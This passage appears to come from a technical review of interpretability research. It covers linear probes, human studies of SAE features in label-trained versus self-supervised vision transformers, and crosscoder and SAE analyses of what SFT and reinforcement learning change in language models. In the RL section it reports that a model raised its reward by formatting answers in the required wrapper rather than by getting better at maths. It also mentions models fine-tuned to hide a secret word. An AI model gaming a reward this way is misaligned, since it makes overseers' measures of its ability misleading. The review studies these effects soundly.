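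With ordinary pictures, self-supervised training can organise a representation by class without labels. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with VICReg, a loss that brings two distorted versions of a picture together while keeping the output dimensions varied and uncorrelated. Assigning each training example to the nearest mean identified the source picture almost perfectly and the class 41% of the time. The network learned to group versions of the same picture early on, but linear probes for the classes kept improving long afterwards. The researchers attribute this later improvement to the part of the loss that keeps the outputs varied.

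### Masked reconstruction in vision

A network that reconstructs hidden patches has to keep a lot of information, but its loss doesn't require that information to be readable by a linear probe. Suppose an encoder produces h and a decoder turns h into pixels. For any invertible transformation T, an encoder that produces T(h) and a decoder that first undoes T give exactly the same reconstruction. T can be nonlinear, whereas the softmax family allows only linear changes.

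If two attributes, s and t, each equal 1 or −1, one encoder can store them as (s, t) and another as (st, t). Both allow perfect reconstruction, because a decoder that can multiply recovers s from the second encoder as st × t. A linear probe for s is 100% accurate on the first encoder. On the second, its accuracy is at most 75% if the four combinations of s and t are equally common, because no straight line classifies more than three of them correctly. Fine-tuning the whole network can remove this gap in accuracy, because the network can learn to multiply.

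Published results for ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet pictures without labels fit this account. The masked autoencoder, which He and colleagues introduced in 2021, reconstructs pixels. MoCo v3 is contrastive, and DINO uses self-distillation. Their accuracies on the ImageNet classes, in per cent, are:

| Model | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 68.0 | 83.6 |
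| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| DINO | 78.2 | 82.8 |

The masked autoencoder is about nine or ten points behind the contrastive and self-distillation models on the linear probe, but slightly ahead after fine-tuning. The models share an architecture and were trained on the same images, but they differ in training length and image distortions as well as in objective. Contrastive learning and self-distillation use distortions that change colour and framing but usually leave the class intact, which directly encourages the models to represent class information.

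Kaiming He and colleagues also compared versions of a larger model, ViT-L, that differed only in decoder depth. Linear-probe accuracy was 65.5% with one decoder block and 73.5% with eight, while accuracy after fine-tuning was almost the same, at 84.8% and 84.9%. They suggest that a deep decoder handles the processing specific to reconstruction, so the last layers of the encoder don't have to specialise in it. Since the loss was the same in both versions, an eight-point gap between two objectives on a linear probe could partly reflect where researchers chose to end the encoder.

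Fine-tuning only the last encoder block of the 73.5% model raised its accuracy to 81.0%, so much of the class information was evidently close to linearly readable. Some of the gain may also have come from what the block learned from more than a million labelled images.

A linear probe can also miss sparse features that share dimensions, like the two features in one dimension described earlier. When Zhou and Klindt compressed many sparse variables into fewer dimensions, the fraction of the variables' variance that a linear readout explained was only the number of dimensions divided by the number of variables. A method that searched for the sparsest explanation of the same activations recovered the variables almost perfectly.

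### Masked, next-token and diffusion language models

Masked and next-token language models both choose among tokens with a softmax, so the theory gives no reason to expect either to represent information more linearly. But at each position, a next-token model has access only to the text so far, while a masked model also has access to later words. In "the old man the boats", only the later words reveal that "man" is a verb, so no probe on a next-token model can reliably read this at "man". Moving the probe to the end of the sentence avoids this problem, though by then the next-token model may have kept only the information that helps it continue the text.

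Weller and colleagues (2025) trained Ettin, a collection of matched pairs of masked and next-token models, on the same data. A masked model with 400 million parameters beat a next-token model with a billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while next-token models were better at generating text. The comparison is well controlled, but the models were fine-tuned for the sentence task, and a linear probe might rank the two objectives differently, as happened in the vision results.

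Diffusion language models such as LLaDA (2025) hide a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and learn to predict the hidden ones. Like BERT, LLaDA is trained with cross-entropy over tokens and uses context from both sides, so the linear argument applies to its last layer too. The information a probe can read should depend on how many tokens are hidden, because the model has less context when most of the text is missing. A fair comparison with a next-token model would have to report probe accuracy at several masking levels.

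### When the probe learns the task itself

A linear probe can use its own weights to learn things that the model doesn't explicitly represent. With 768 activations as input, it can usually fit any assignment of two labels to 769 examples. Testing on new examples rules out simple memorisation, but the same words appear in both the training and the test text. A probe for parts of speech can therefore do well by identifying each word and assigning its most common tag.

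Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how well a probe can do by memorising words. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If probes on two models both reach 97% on parts of speech, but score 70% and 92% on the control task, the first result is better evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

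The correction can change which representation ranks higher. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo were slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective. An objective that preserves the identity of each word well could similarly gain an advantage in probe accuracy over one that doesn't.

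Ben-Shaul and colleagues applied a related check to images by replacing some or all of the class labels with random ones. As self-supervised training went on, linear probes improved more on the real labels than on the random ones, so the gain wasn't just a general improvement in how well a probe could fit any labels.

### When the model does not use what the probe reads

Even a highly selective probe can't show that the model relies on a property. In the cat-and-dog example, a network with b = 1 and w₂ = 0 allows a perfect probe for fluffiness, but its classifier gives the fluffiness coordinate no weight. To test whether the model relies on a property, researchers take the unit vector u along the direction the probe found, replace h with h − (u · h)u, which removes the component along u, and run the rest of the network. In the example, every prediction stays the same.

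Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed linearly readable properties, such as part of speech, from BERT's representations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much removing that property worsened the predictions. Ranking objectives by probe accuracy could therefore favour a model whose most readable information has little effect on its predictions.

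Interventions need controls too, because removing any direction does some damage. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the effect of removing a property's directions with the effect of removing random ones. A direction for one property may also encode a correlated one, such as word frequency along with part of speech, so a large effect can overstate the property's role. The effect can also understate that role if later layers recover the property from a nonlinear trace that the removal left behind.

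## Vision models trained with and without labels compared

A linear probe can find a property in a network even when none of the network's features makes sense to a person, so researchers have to examine the features themselves to learn whether training with labels makes them easier to understand. They have done this since 2017, first by matching neurons to labelled concepts and later by asking people what a feature responds to.

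### Early comparisons of single neurons

*Network Dissection* compared AlexNets trained on object or scene labels with AlexNets trained without labels on one of ten tasks, such as colouring grey pictures, solving jigsaw puzzles, ordering video frames or predicting sound. In the last convolutional layer, the label-free networks had many neurons that detected textures but relatively few that detected objects. The network trained on Places365 scene labels detected the most distinct concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* covered 12 label-free networks and found the same pattern.

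The training task also affected which detectors appeared. The colouring network, which saw only greyscale pictures, had almost no colour detectors, while the jigsaw and sound networks had some detectors for objects and parts. Bau and colleagues suggest that neurons come to represent whatever concepts the task requires, and that textures may be enough for colouring a picture.

The number of detectors also depended on factors other than whether a network was trained with labels. Scene labels produced more detectors than object labels. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, reduced the number considerably, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Randomly rotating the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier removed 80% of the concepts it had detected, even though rotation preserves the layer's information. A low count for a label-free network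 therefore may not mean that it lacked the concepts.

Contrastive learning later replaced most of these tasks. *Contrasting contrastive and supervised models interpretability* (You, 2021), an MIT master's thesis, dissected a contrastive network and an equivalent network trained on labels. Neurons in the label-trained network tended to respond to whole objects, while those in the contrastive network tended to respond to parts, such as the top half of a dog or the left half of a person. The contrastive representations were also less sparse but transferred better to fine-grained classification.

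It isn't obvious which of these networks is easier to interpret. A neuron that fires on exactly the top half of every dog has an IoU of 0.5 with the concept "dog". That is far above the threshold of 0.04, so the neuron counts as a dog detector, just as one that fires on the whole animal does. The number of detectors therefore doesn't always reflect the difference that You describes.

*UniMoCo* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2021), the best-controlled of these early comparisons, varied the number of labels within one method. It trained ResNet-50s with a contrastive loss on the same 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, with labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of them. Pictures with the same label counted as matching pairs.

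The number of different concepts detected showed no clear trend as the share of labels increased, and was highest with 10% of the labels. The number of neurons that detected any concept rose with the share of labels, but even the contrastive network without labels had more such neurons than a network trained on all the labels with cross-entropy. Dai and colleagues conclude that labels are not critical to interpretability, which fits their results for the variety of concepts but not for the number of neurons that detect them.

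In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) measured interpretability without relying on single neurons. They grouped a network's representations into clusters and tested how well a simple predictor could predict a picture's cluster from its human-labelled concepts. This reverses the usual linear probe, which predicts concepts from representations. The two kinds of probe ranked self-supervised networks differently, so a network that does well on linear probes does not necessarily organise pictures in ways that people can describe.

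### Six vision transformers and 377 people

The largest comparison using human participants so far is the study by Colin and colleagues, the source of this report's first example. It covers two vision transformers trained on labels, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, and four foundation models of the ViT-B size: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions. CLIP was trained to pick the right caption for a picture from a batch, while SigLIP was trained to judge each pair of picture and caption separately.

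For each model, the researchers trained an SAE on the last layer's activations for the ImageNet training pictures. The SAE had ten times as many features as the layer had dimensions (3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others) and used 38 of them for each image patch. They then trained a linear classifier for ImageNet on the frozen model so they could estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

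To choose comparable features, they took one picture from each of 559 broad classes and, for each model, selected the three features that contributed most to the prediction on that picture. They left out features active on more than 10% of patches. Some features were selected for several pictures, so the number of different features among each model's 1,677 selections ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

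Participants saw one synthetic image and nine natural pictures that strongly activated the feature, along with heatmaps of where it was active. In the click task, they had to find the feature on a new picture. In the other task, they described the feature in a short text and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the attention checks.

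The study scored descriptions in two ways. The first, plausibility, is the similarity that a CLIP model assigns between the description and crops of the nine pictures around the feature's strongest activation. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature score 0.19 on average. The second, agreement, is the similarity between the descriptions that different people gave for the same feature. The median scores were:

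| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S/16, labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The label-trained ViT-B scored significantly higher than all four foundation models of its size in both tasks. The smaller ViT-S scored only slightly higher than CLIP and DINOv3 in the click task but clearly higher in the naming task. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its features worst and described them least consistently.

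The naming result doesn't depend on using CLIP, one of the models tested, as the judge. With six other image-and-text models as judges, the label-trained ViT-B still scored highest among the five models of its size, and SigLIP scored lowest even when the judge was a SigLIP model. Both label-trained models also stayed ahead with whole pictures instead of crops.

The click result is less secure because it depends on which method produced the heatmaps used to score the clicks. The first heatmaps came from RISE, which hides parts of the picture and records how the feature's activation changes. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, HSIC, the scores were 73.8 for ViT-B, 72.4 for DINOv3, 72.2 for CLIP, 69.2 for ViT-S, 64.9 for DINOv2 and 57.8 for SigLIP. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and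 CLIP.

The SAEs also differed in quality, but these differences don't obviously explain the ranking. They reconstructed the label-trained models worst, explaining about 71% of the variance, and SigLIP best, at 90%. For each model, a second SAE trained with a different random seed recovered between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of the features. With only the recovered features, both label-trained models still ranked above the others in the click task.

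Automatic scores would make it easier to test more models, but the choice of score can itself create a gap between them. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), features of VideoMAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of videos, scored 0.97 for monosemanticity, against 0.32–0.37 for DINOv2. Each score used the model's own measure of similarity. With CLIP as a common measure, both models scored about 0.68. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues found that established measures for vision SAEs did not correlate with one another or with a description-based score that the team had validated in a user study.

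### Focal features and human categories

Two properties of the models went with higher scores. The first is how focal a feature is, meaning how far its activation is concentrated in a small part of the picture. Colin and colleagues measured this on the heatmaps with the Hoyer index:

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

where xᵢ is the value at pixel i and n is the number of pixels. With four pixels, the heatmap (1, 1, 1, 1) has an index of 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) has 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) has 1. Across the six models, the average index had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score and 0.99 with plausibility. The explanation they offer is that a focal feature points to something definite, such as a part or a texture, while a diffuse one leaves people to guess what the active regions have in common.

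The index does not measure whether the active pixels are adjacent. A second measure, how well the heatmap compresses, partly captures this grouping. Its correlation with the click score was −0.64, which was in the expected direction but not significant.

Random clicks tend to score lower on focal features, so the scoring rule does not automatically favour such features, even though the index and the answer key come from the same heatmaps. If a share q of the picture has below-average activation, a random click scores 75 − 50q on average. That is 50 when q is 0.5, but only 35 when q is 0.8, as it might be for a focal feature.

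People don't click at random, however. ImageNet pictures usually show one main object, and a person who understood nothing about a feature could click on that object. This strategy would score well for a model whose important features tend to respond to the labelled object. To measure the effect, researchers could repeat the older two-picture task's control with uninformative examples.

The second property is coarse agreement with human categories. In the THINGS dataset, people saw three pictures of different objects and picked the one least like the other two. The models picked the same picture as people in 41–51% of cases, where chance is 33%. Models that agreed with people more often tended to have higher click scores (correlation 0.84). Agreement on finer visual similarities was higher, at 84–88%, but was not significantly related to the click score (correlation −0.41).

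Task performance was not a reliable guide to the click score either. The score's correlation was −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 with accuracy at dividing scenes into labelled regions, and 0.12 with performance on a test of grouping patches by object. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. *Network Dissection*, by contrast, had found that networks with more object detectors also tended to be more accurate on a new task, recognising actions. It counted neurons that matched labelled objects, so its measure was closer to classification than the click score was.

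### How much six models can show

With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with coarse agreement is about 0.09 to 0.98. For ImageNet accuracy, it is −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a strong trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The contrast between the two also depends on the type of correlation. The full paper labels its coefficients as Spearman correlations, which compare only rank orders. But with six models and no ties, no Spearman correlation can fall between 0.886 and 0.943, so 0.91 can't be one. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre), a shorter account of the click task, gives the same coefficients as r, the usual symbol for Pearson correlations,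 and lists each model's scores. Pearson correlations calculated from those scores match the published values.

The click score has a rank correlation of 0.77 with coarse agreement and −0.75 with ImageNet accuracy. These correlations are almost equally strong, and neither is significant. The click score also has a rank correlation of −0.77 with the SAE's reconstruction quality, which nobody has proposed as a cause of interpretability. Excluding the label-trained ViT-B lowers the Pearson correlation with coarse agreement from 0.84 to 0.77, which is no longer significant.

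The researchers also tested 11 properties against the click score. A strict correction for that many tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0045, which the result for focal activation (p = 0.011) doesn't meet. The correlation of 0.99 between focal activation and plausibility does meet it, even when the correction covers tests against all three interpretability scores. The link with focal features is therefore the better supported of the two, but it is based on six models that differ in many other ways.

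The comparison between kinds of training has the same weakness. The very low p-values come from thousands of responses, so they are good evidence that these particular models differ. They are much weaker evidence about label training in general, because only two of the six models were trained with labels. Even if the kind of training made no difference, those two would take the top two places by chance 1 time in 15.

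Click scores also differ widely between models trained in similar ways. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions but are 8.3 points apart. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have similar objectives and are 8.6 points apart. Both gaps are larger than the 6.3-point gap between the label-trained ViT-B and CLIP, the best foundation model in the click task.

### What else differs between the models

Colin and colleagues find the gap both with and without captions, and infer that the common factor is "foundation-style pretraining itself". But that style of pretraining combines an objective with far more data than ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures and *DINOv2* (2023) on 142 million, and most of the data in *DINOv3* (2025) came from 1.7 billion pictures selected from Instagram posts. A model trained on a wider range of pictures may need features that rarely occur in ImageNet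 and look odd there, whatever its objective.

Both the training pictures for the SAEs and the test pictures also came from ImageNet, and the researchers chose features by how much they helped to predict ImageNet classes. The label-trained models are ImageNet classifiers, so they had already learned features for this task. The other four models were trained for different objectives, and a classifier fitted afterwards had to pick out whichever of their features were useful for predicting ImageNet classes. The selection may therefore have found the clearest features of the label-trained models but not those of the others.

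The choice of layer could have a similar effect. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) compared contrastive and label-based training in the same architecture on simple image data. The two methods produced similar representations in the middle layers, but these diverged rapidly in the last few layers, which fitted each method's own objective. Colin and colleagues tested only the last layer. In a classifier, images of the same class cluster most tightly there, which should make features easy to match to familiar objects. The difference in interpretability could be much smaller in the middle layers.

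DINOv2's smaller patches may have affected its score, but patch size can't explain SigLIP's low score, because SigLIP uses the same patch size as CLIP.

The two DINO models didn't learn from scratch, either. They learned to reproduce the outputs of much larger networks. *DINOv2* states that its smaller models are distilled from its largest, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and the ViT-B in *DINOv3* is distilled from a model with 6.7 billion. So although the study compared models of the same size, neither the DINO models nor the label-trained ViT-B can show what self-distillation from scratch would do at that size.

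### Did a local objective help DINOv3?

Colin and colleagues describe DINOv3 as an encouraging exception among the foundation models because its training objective explicitly promotes local features. If they are right, developers could improve interpretability by adding a term to the loss.

The term in question is called Gram anchoring. During long training runs, the developers of DINOv3 found that classification kept improving while the representations of individual patches became less distinct. A patch would come to resemble many unrelated patches elsewhere in the picture. To prevent this, they added the loss

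‖X Xᵀ − G Gᵀ‖²

where each row of X is the current model's representation of one patch, scaled to length one, and G holds the same patches as represented by an earlier version of the model. Each entry of X Xᵀ is the similarity between two patches. The loss therefore preserves which patches resemble one another but allows the representations to move. Rotating all of them leaves it unchanged, so it can't give single neurons a meaning.

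Gram anchoring worked as intended in the 6.7-billion-parameter model. With the best settings, it raised a score for labelling the regions of a scene from 50.3 to 55.7. But *DINOv3* says the developers did not use it when they distilled the smaller models, because they saw no decline in patch consistency there. The ViT-B in the click task was therefore never trained with Gram anchoring. It could have inherited more local features from its teacher, but the study didn't test that.

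The other models don't support the explanation very well. CLIP has no loss on individual patches, but its click score is almost the same as DINOv3's. DINOv2 scored lowest of all, even though it has a patch loss, called iBOT, which trains the model to predict its teacher's output for each patch. The two models with patch losses average 75.3, and the two caption models average 75.6.

An experiment shows that adding a patch loss doesn't necessarily make a representation more local. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained pairs of vision transformers for 300 epochs on the same ImageNet pictures. Both models in each pair used DINO's loss on the whole picture, and one also used iBOT's patch loss, with parts of its input hidden. All other settings were the same.

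The locality score is the share of patches in a small, enlarged crop that best match a patch inside the cropped area of the original picture. Adding iBOT lowered the score by 11.8 percentage points in ViT-S and 16.9 in ViT-B, but raised it by 3.3 in ViT-L and 4.0 in ViT-H. In ViT-B, a patch on a window came to resemble the whole building around it.

Gram anchoring partly repaired the damage in ViT-B. The share of correct matches rose from 24.8% to 30.1% when the anchor was an earlier version of the same model, and to 40.8% when it was a model trained without iBOT. In ViT-L, neither anchor consistently improved matching.

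In the last layers of the larger models, linear probes also became worse at recovering colours, edges and textures, while in ViT-S and ViT-B they recovered this information about as well as before. The same change of objective can therefore have opposite effects in a small and a large model, and on two measures of the same model, so findings from ViT-B models may not hold for larger ones.

Weng and colleagues did not ask people to interpret any features, and similarity between patches isn't the same as the focal activation of an SAE feature. But if focal activation makes features easier to understand, people should do worse at interpreting features from the study's ViT-B trained with iBOT than from the one trained without it, and better again after Gram anchoring. These models could test this idea much more directly than another comparison of public foundation models.

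### An experiment that would isolate the objective

Some conclusions hold despite these objections. Among the six models, people understood the last-layer features of the label-trained ViT-B best, and it kept its advantage in naming with every automatic judge. High accuracy and confident descriptions are not enough to show that a model's features are interpretable. CLIP and DINOv3 scored almost 80 in the click task with the original heatmaps, so self-supervised features can still be quite interpretable. The evidence doesn't establish that labels caused ViT-B's advantage, or that a local loss caused DINOv3's lead over DINOv2.

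To test the effect of labels, researchers could train ViT-B/16 from scratch on the same ImageNet pictures with several objectives: cross-entropy on labels, contrastive learning with and without labels, DINO with and without iBOT, and masked reconstruction. They would use the same image distortions, optimiser and number of steps for every network, and train at least four networks per objective with different random seeds. Comparing contrastive learning with and without labels would separate the effect of labels from that of the loss function, as Dai and colleagues did with ResNets. Training more networks on broader or narrower classes would show whether any advantage depends on how closely the labels match people's concepts.

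The features should come from the middle layers as well as the last one, and each network should have several SAEs. Half could be the features that matter most for ImageNet classes, and the other half a random sample of the features that are active on pictures from another dataset. If the label-trained networks score higher only on the first half, the selection method is probably the reason. The click task would need heatmaps from both RISE and HSIC, as well as the control with uninformative examples.

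Most of the cost would be in training the networks rather than testing people. Colin and colleagues analysed about 40 participants per model in the click task and paid each $2.95, or about $120 per model. At that rate, testing one layer of 24 networks, four for each of six objectives, would cost under $3,000 in payments, before allowing for excluded participants and control trials. Repeating the experiment with ViT-L, where Weng and colleagues saw the effect of iBOT on patch matching reverse, would add considerably to the cost.

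## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change inside a language model

Comparisons of vision models usually involve networks that started from different random weights. A chat or reasoning model starts from the weights of its base model, so researchers can ask what a second objective changed in a network they have already studied. The two models share an architecture and most of their training, but the text, learning rate and training length usually change along with the objective.

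### How a crosscoder compares two models

Fitting a separate SAE to each model works poorly for this purpose, because two SAEs can find different features even in the same network. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models instead. It takes the activations of the base model and the tuned model on the same text and computes a single strength fᵢ for each feature. It then rebuilds both sets of activations from these strengths:

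ĥ(base) = Σ fᵢbᵢ + c,  ĥ(tuned) = Σ fᵢtᵢ + c′

Feature i has the vector bᵢ in the base model and tᵢ in the tuned one. If only the tuned model uses the feature, bᵢ should shrink to almost nothing. The relative norm measures this:

‖tᵢ‖ / (‖bᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖)

A score of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models. A score near 1 suggests that tuning added the feature, and a score near 0 suggests that tuning removed it. At 0.8, the feature's vector is four times as long in the tuned model as in the base model.

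The score compares how strongly the two models use a feature. It doesn't measure how easy the feature is to understand. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that tuning created from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

### Features that only look new, and new features that go missing

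The first crosscoders kept their features sparse with a penalty on Σ fᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖). This penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model in two ways.

Shrinkage can make a crosscoder treat a feature the base model already has as new. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the tuned model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, so its true score is 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.77. With the feature's strength fixed at 1, the crosscoder chooses vector lengths t for the tuned model and b for the base model that minimise the squared error plus 0.6 times each length. For the tuned model, (1 − t)² + 0.6t is lowest at t = 0.7. For the base model, (0.3 − b)² + 0.6b is lowest at b = 0. The measured score is therefore 1, which wrongly implies that the feature is entirely new.

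The other is splitting, where a crosscoder can represent one shared feature with two dictionary entries, one for each model, that always fire together. The penalty is the same as for a single shared entry, so nothing discourages the split.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to check how often a crosscoder wrongly labels shared features as exclusive to one model. A crosscoder with the original penalty labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model's activations. The team then used BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest feature activations in each batch and doesn't penalise the length of feature vectors. Under this rule, splitting a shared feature in two uses up two of the limited places in the batch instead of one. Most of the features that this crosscoder labelled as exclusive passed the check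 that they weren't also present in the base model's activations.

They also added features from the chat model to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions early in an answer, compared with 6% for the lower-scoring half. With the original penalty, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half.

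Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss features that are exclusive to one model. Training favours shared features because they help reconstruct both models' activations, while an exclusive feature helps with only one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built artificial data from 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model, and found that crosscoders learned the exclusive ones later. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive features but usually produced more false positives.

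The problem is worst when fine-tuning changes the model only slightly. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as hiding a secret word. Standard crosscoders fail to find the features behind the new behaviour because those features are rare and weak, so leaving them out barely affects the reconstruction error. Finding no new features with a standard crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

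### Supervised and reinforcement learning on the same problems

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. They tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same 47,000 maths problems. In SFT, the models imitated full solutions written by a larger model, a form of distillation. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

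In the middle layer, most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. But SFT produced many features above 0.8 and a fair number close to 0, while reinforcement learning produced few of either. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and reinforcement-learned models together showed the same pattern, as did repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. SFT penalises every departure from the teacher's wording, while the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the answer, so a model can keep its own way of reasoning. Test scores fit this explanation. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

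The loss was not the only difference in this comparison, however. All the models trained on the same problems, but the SFT models learned from another model's text and the others from their own. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for SFT. Either difference could produce more new features even if the loss had no effect.

The crosscoders may exaggerate the contrast too, because they used the original penalty. In the worked example, contributions of 1 and 0.3 gave a score of 1. Contributions of 1 and 0.9 would give 0.54, close to the true 0.53. So the penalty can make a feature that changed a lot look new, while one that changed little still scores near the middle. Small new features may be missed entirely. I think the direction of the result is plausible, but the number of exclusive features doesn't measure its size well.

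A second finding, about timing, is harder to trust. The 50 most exclusive features stayed largely the same throughout SFT, while in reinforcement learning they changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues warn that the same feature number may refer to different features in different crosscoders. Few features stood out after reinforcement learning, so small errors could also have changed the top 50.

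### Removing and amplifying the features that matter

Shi and colleagues wanted to find out which features help reinforcement-learned models on tasks other than maths. From five multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learned model got right. They then looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement-learned model at the last token of these questions. They found 50 features that were more active on all five tests for Qwen3-4B, and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

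They then set these features to zero in the reinforcement-learned models and fixed them at a high value in the base models. LogiQA and PIQA played no part in choosing the features. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Qwen3-4B, removed after RL | Qwen3-4B, amplified in base | Qwen2.5-7B, removed after RL | Qwen2.5-7B, amplified in base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
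| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

These figures cover only the selected questions, where the reinforcement-learned model started at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance could only lower the former's score and raise the latter's. If amplification simply made the base model answer at random, it would get about 25% of four-option questions right and 50% of two-option ones. The gains on LogiQA, which has four options, are almost exactly what guessing would give. Those on PIQA, which has two, are below that level, and those on SciQ are well above it. The study doesn't report a control with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect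 is specific to these ones.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided the matching problem by training a single SAE on activations pooled from every stage of a run. They used 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saved over 600 steps of reinforcement learning on maths. A feature such as 4974 therefore refers to the same direction at every checkpoint, so a change in its average activation reflects a change in the model.

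About ten features accounted for most of the change in layer 27, one of the last. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that weakened responded to things mentioned in the problem, units and connecting text. The largest change in any feature was more than four times as big in layer 27 as in layer 6 or 13. Most of the strengthening happened within the first 50 training steps.

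The reward helps explain this pattern because it required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags, so the model could increase its reward by formatting answers properly without getting better at maths. Du and colleagues therefore measured both strict accuracy, which requires the right answer in the right wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the wrapper.

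They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the activations of the original model, without any training:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Before RL, with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The confidence intervals correspond to a test of 120 problems, so the steered model solved only two more than the model trained with reinforcement learning, and it's fair to call them equal. The paper's summary gives the recovered share of the gain as around 80%, but by these figures it is slightly over 100%. Steering in random directions had no such effect, and doubling the best steering strength reduced strict accuracy to zero.

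Most of the early gain was therefore in presentation. Another 2,000 steps of training did improve the maths, raising lenient accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408, but much of that improvement may come from ability the model already had. Du and colleagues found 29 problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning. When they gave the version from before reinforcement learning 64 tries at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and a single try succeeded 23.5% of the time on average.

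Steering couldn't reproduce the part of the gain that depends on arithmetic. Removing a small set of arithmetic features from the reinforcement-learned model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features had little effect. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the original model recovered only about 0.06 of the 0.34 gain. These features stayed active throughout the reinforcement-learned model's answer but faded in the original model.

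The SAE also left slightly more than half of the variance in the activations unexplained, and important changes could lie there. When Minder and colleagues compared base and chat models, they found that the part of the activations their crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference over full answers as the crosscoder's features did.

### Do the two accounts agree?

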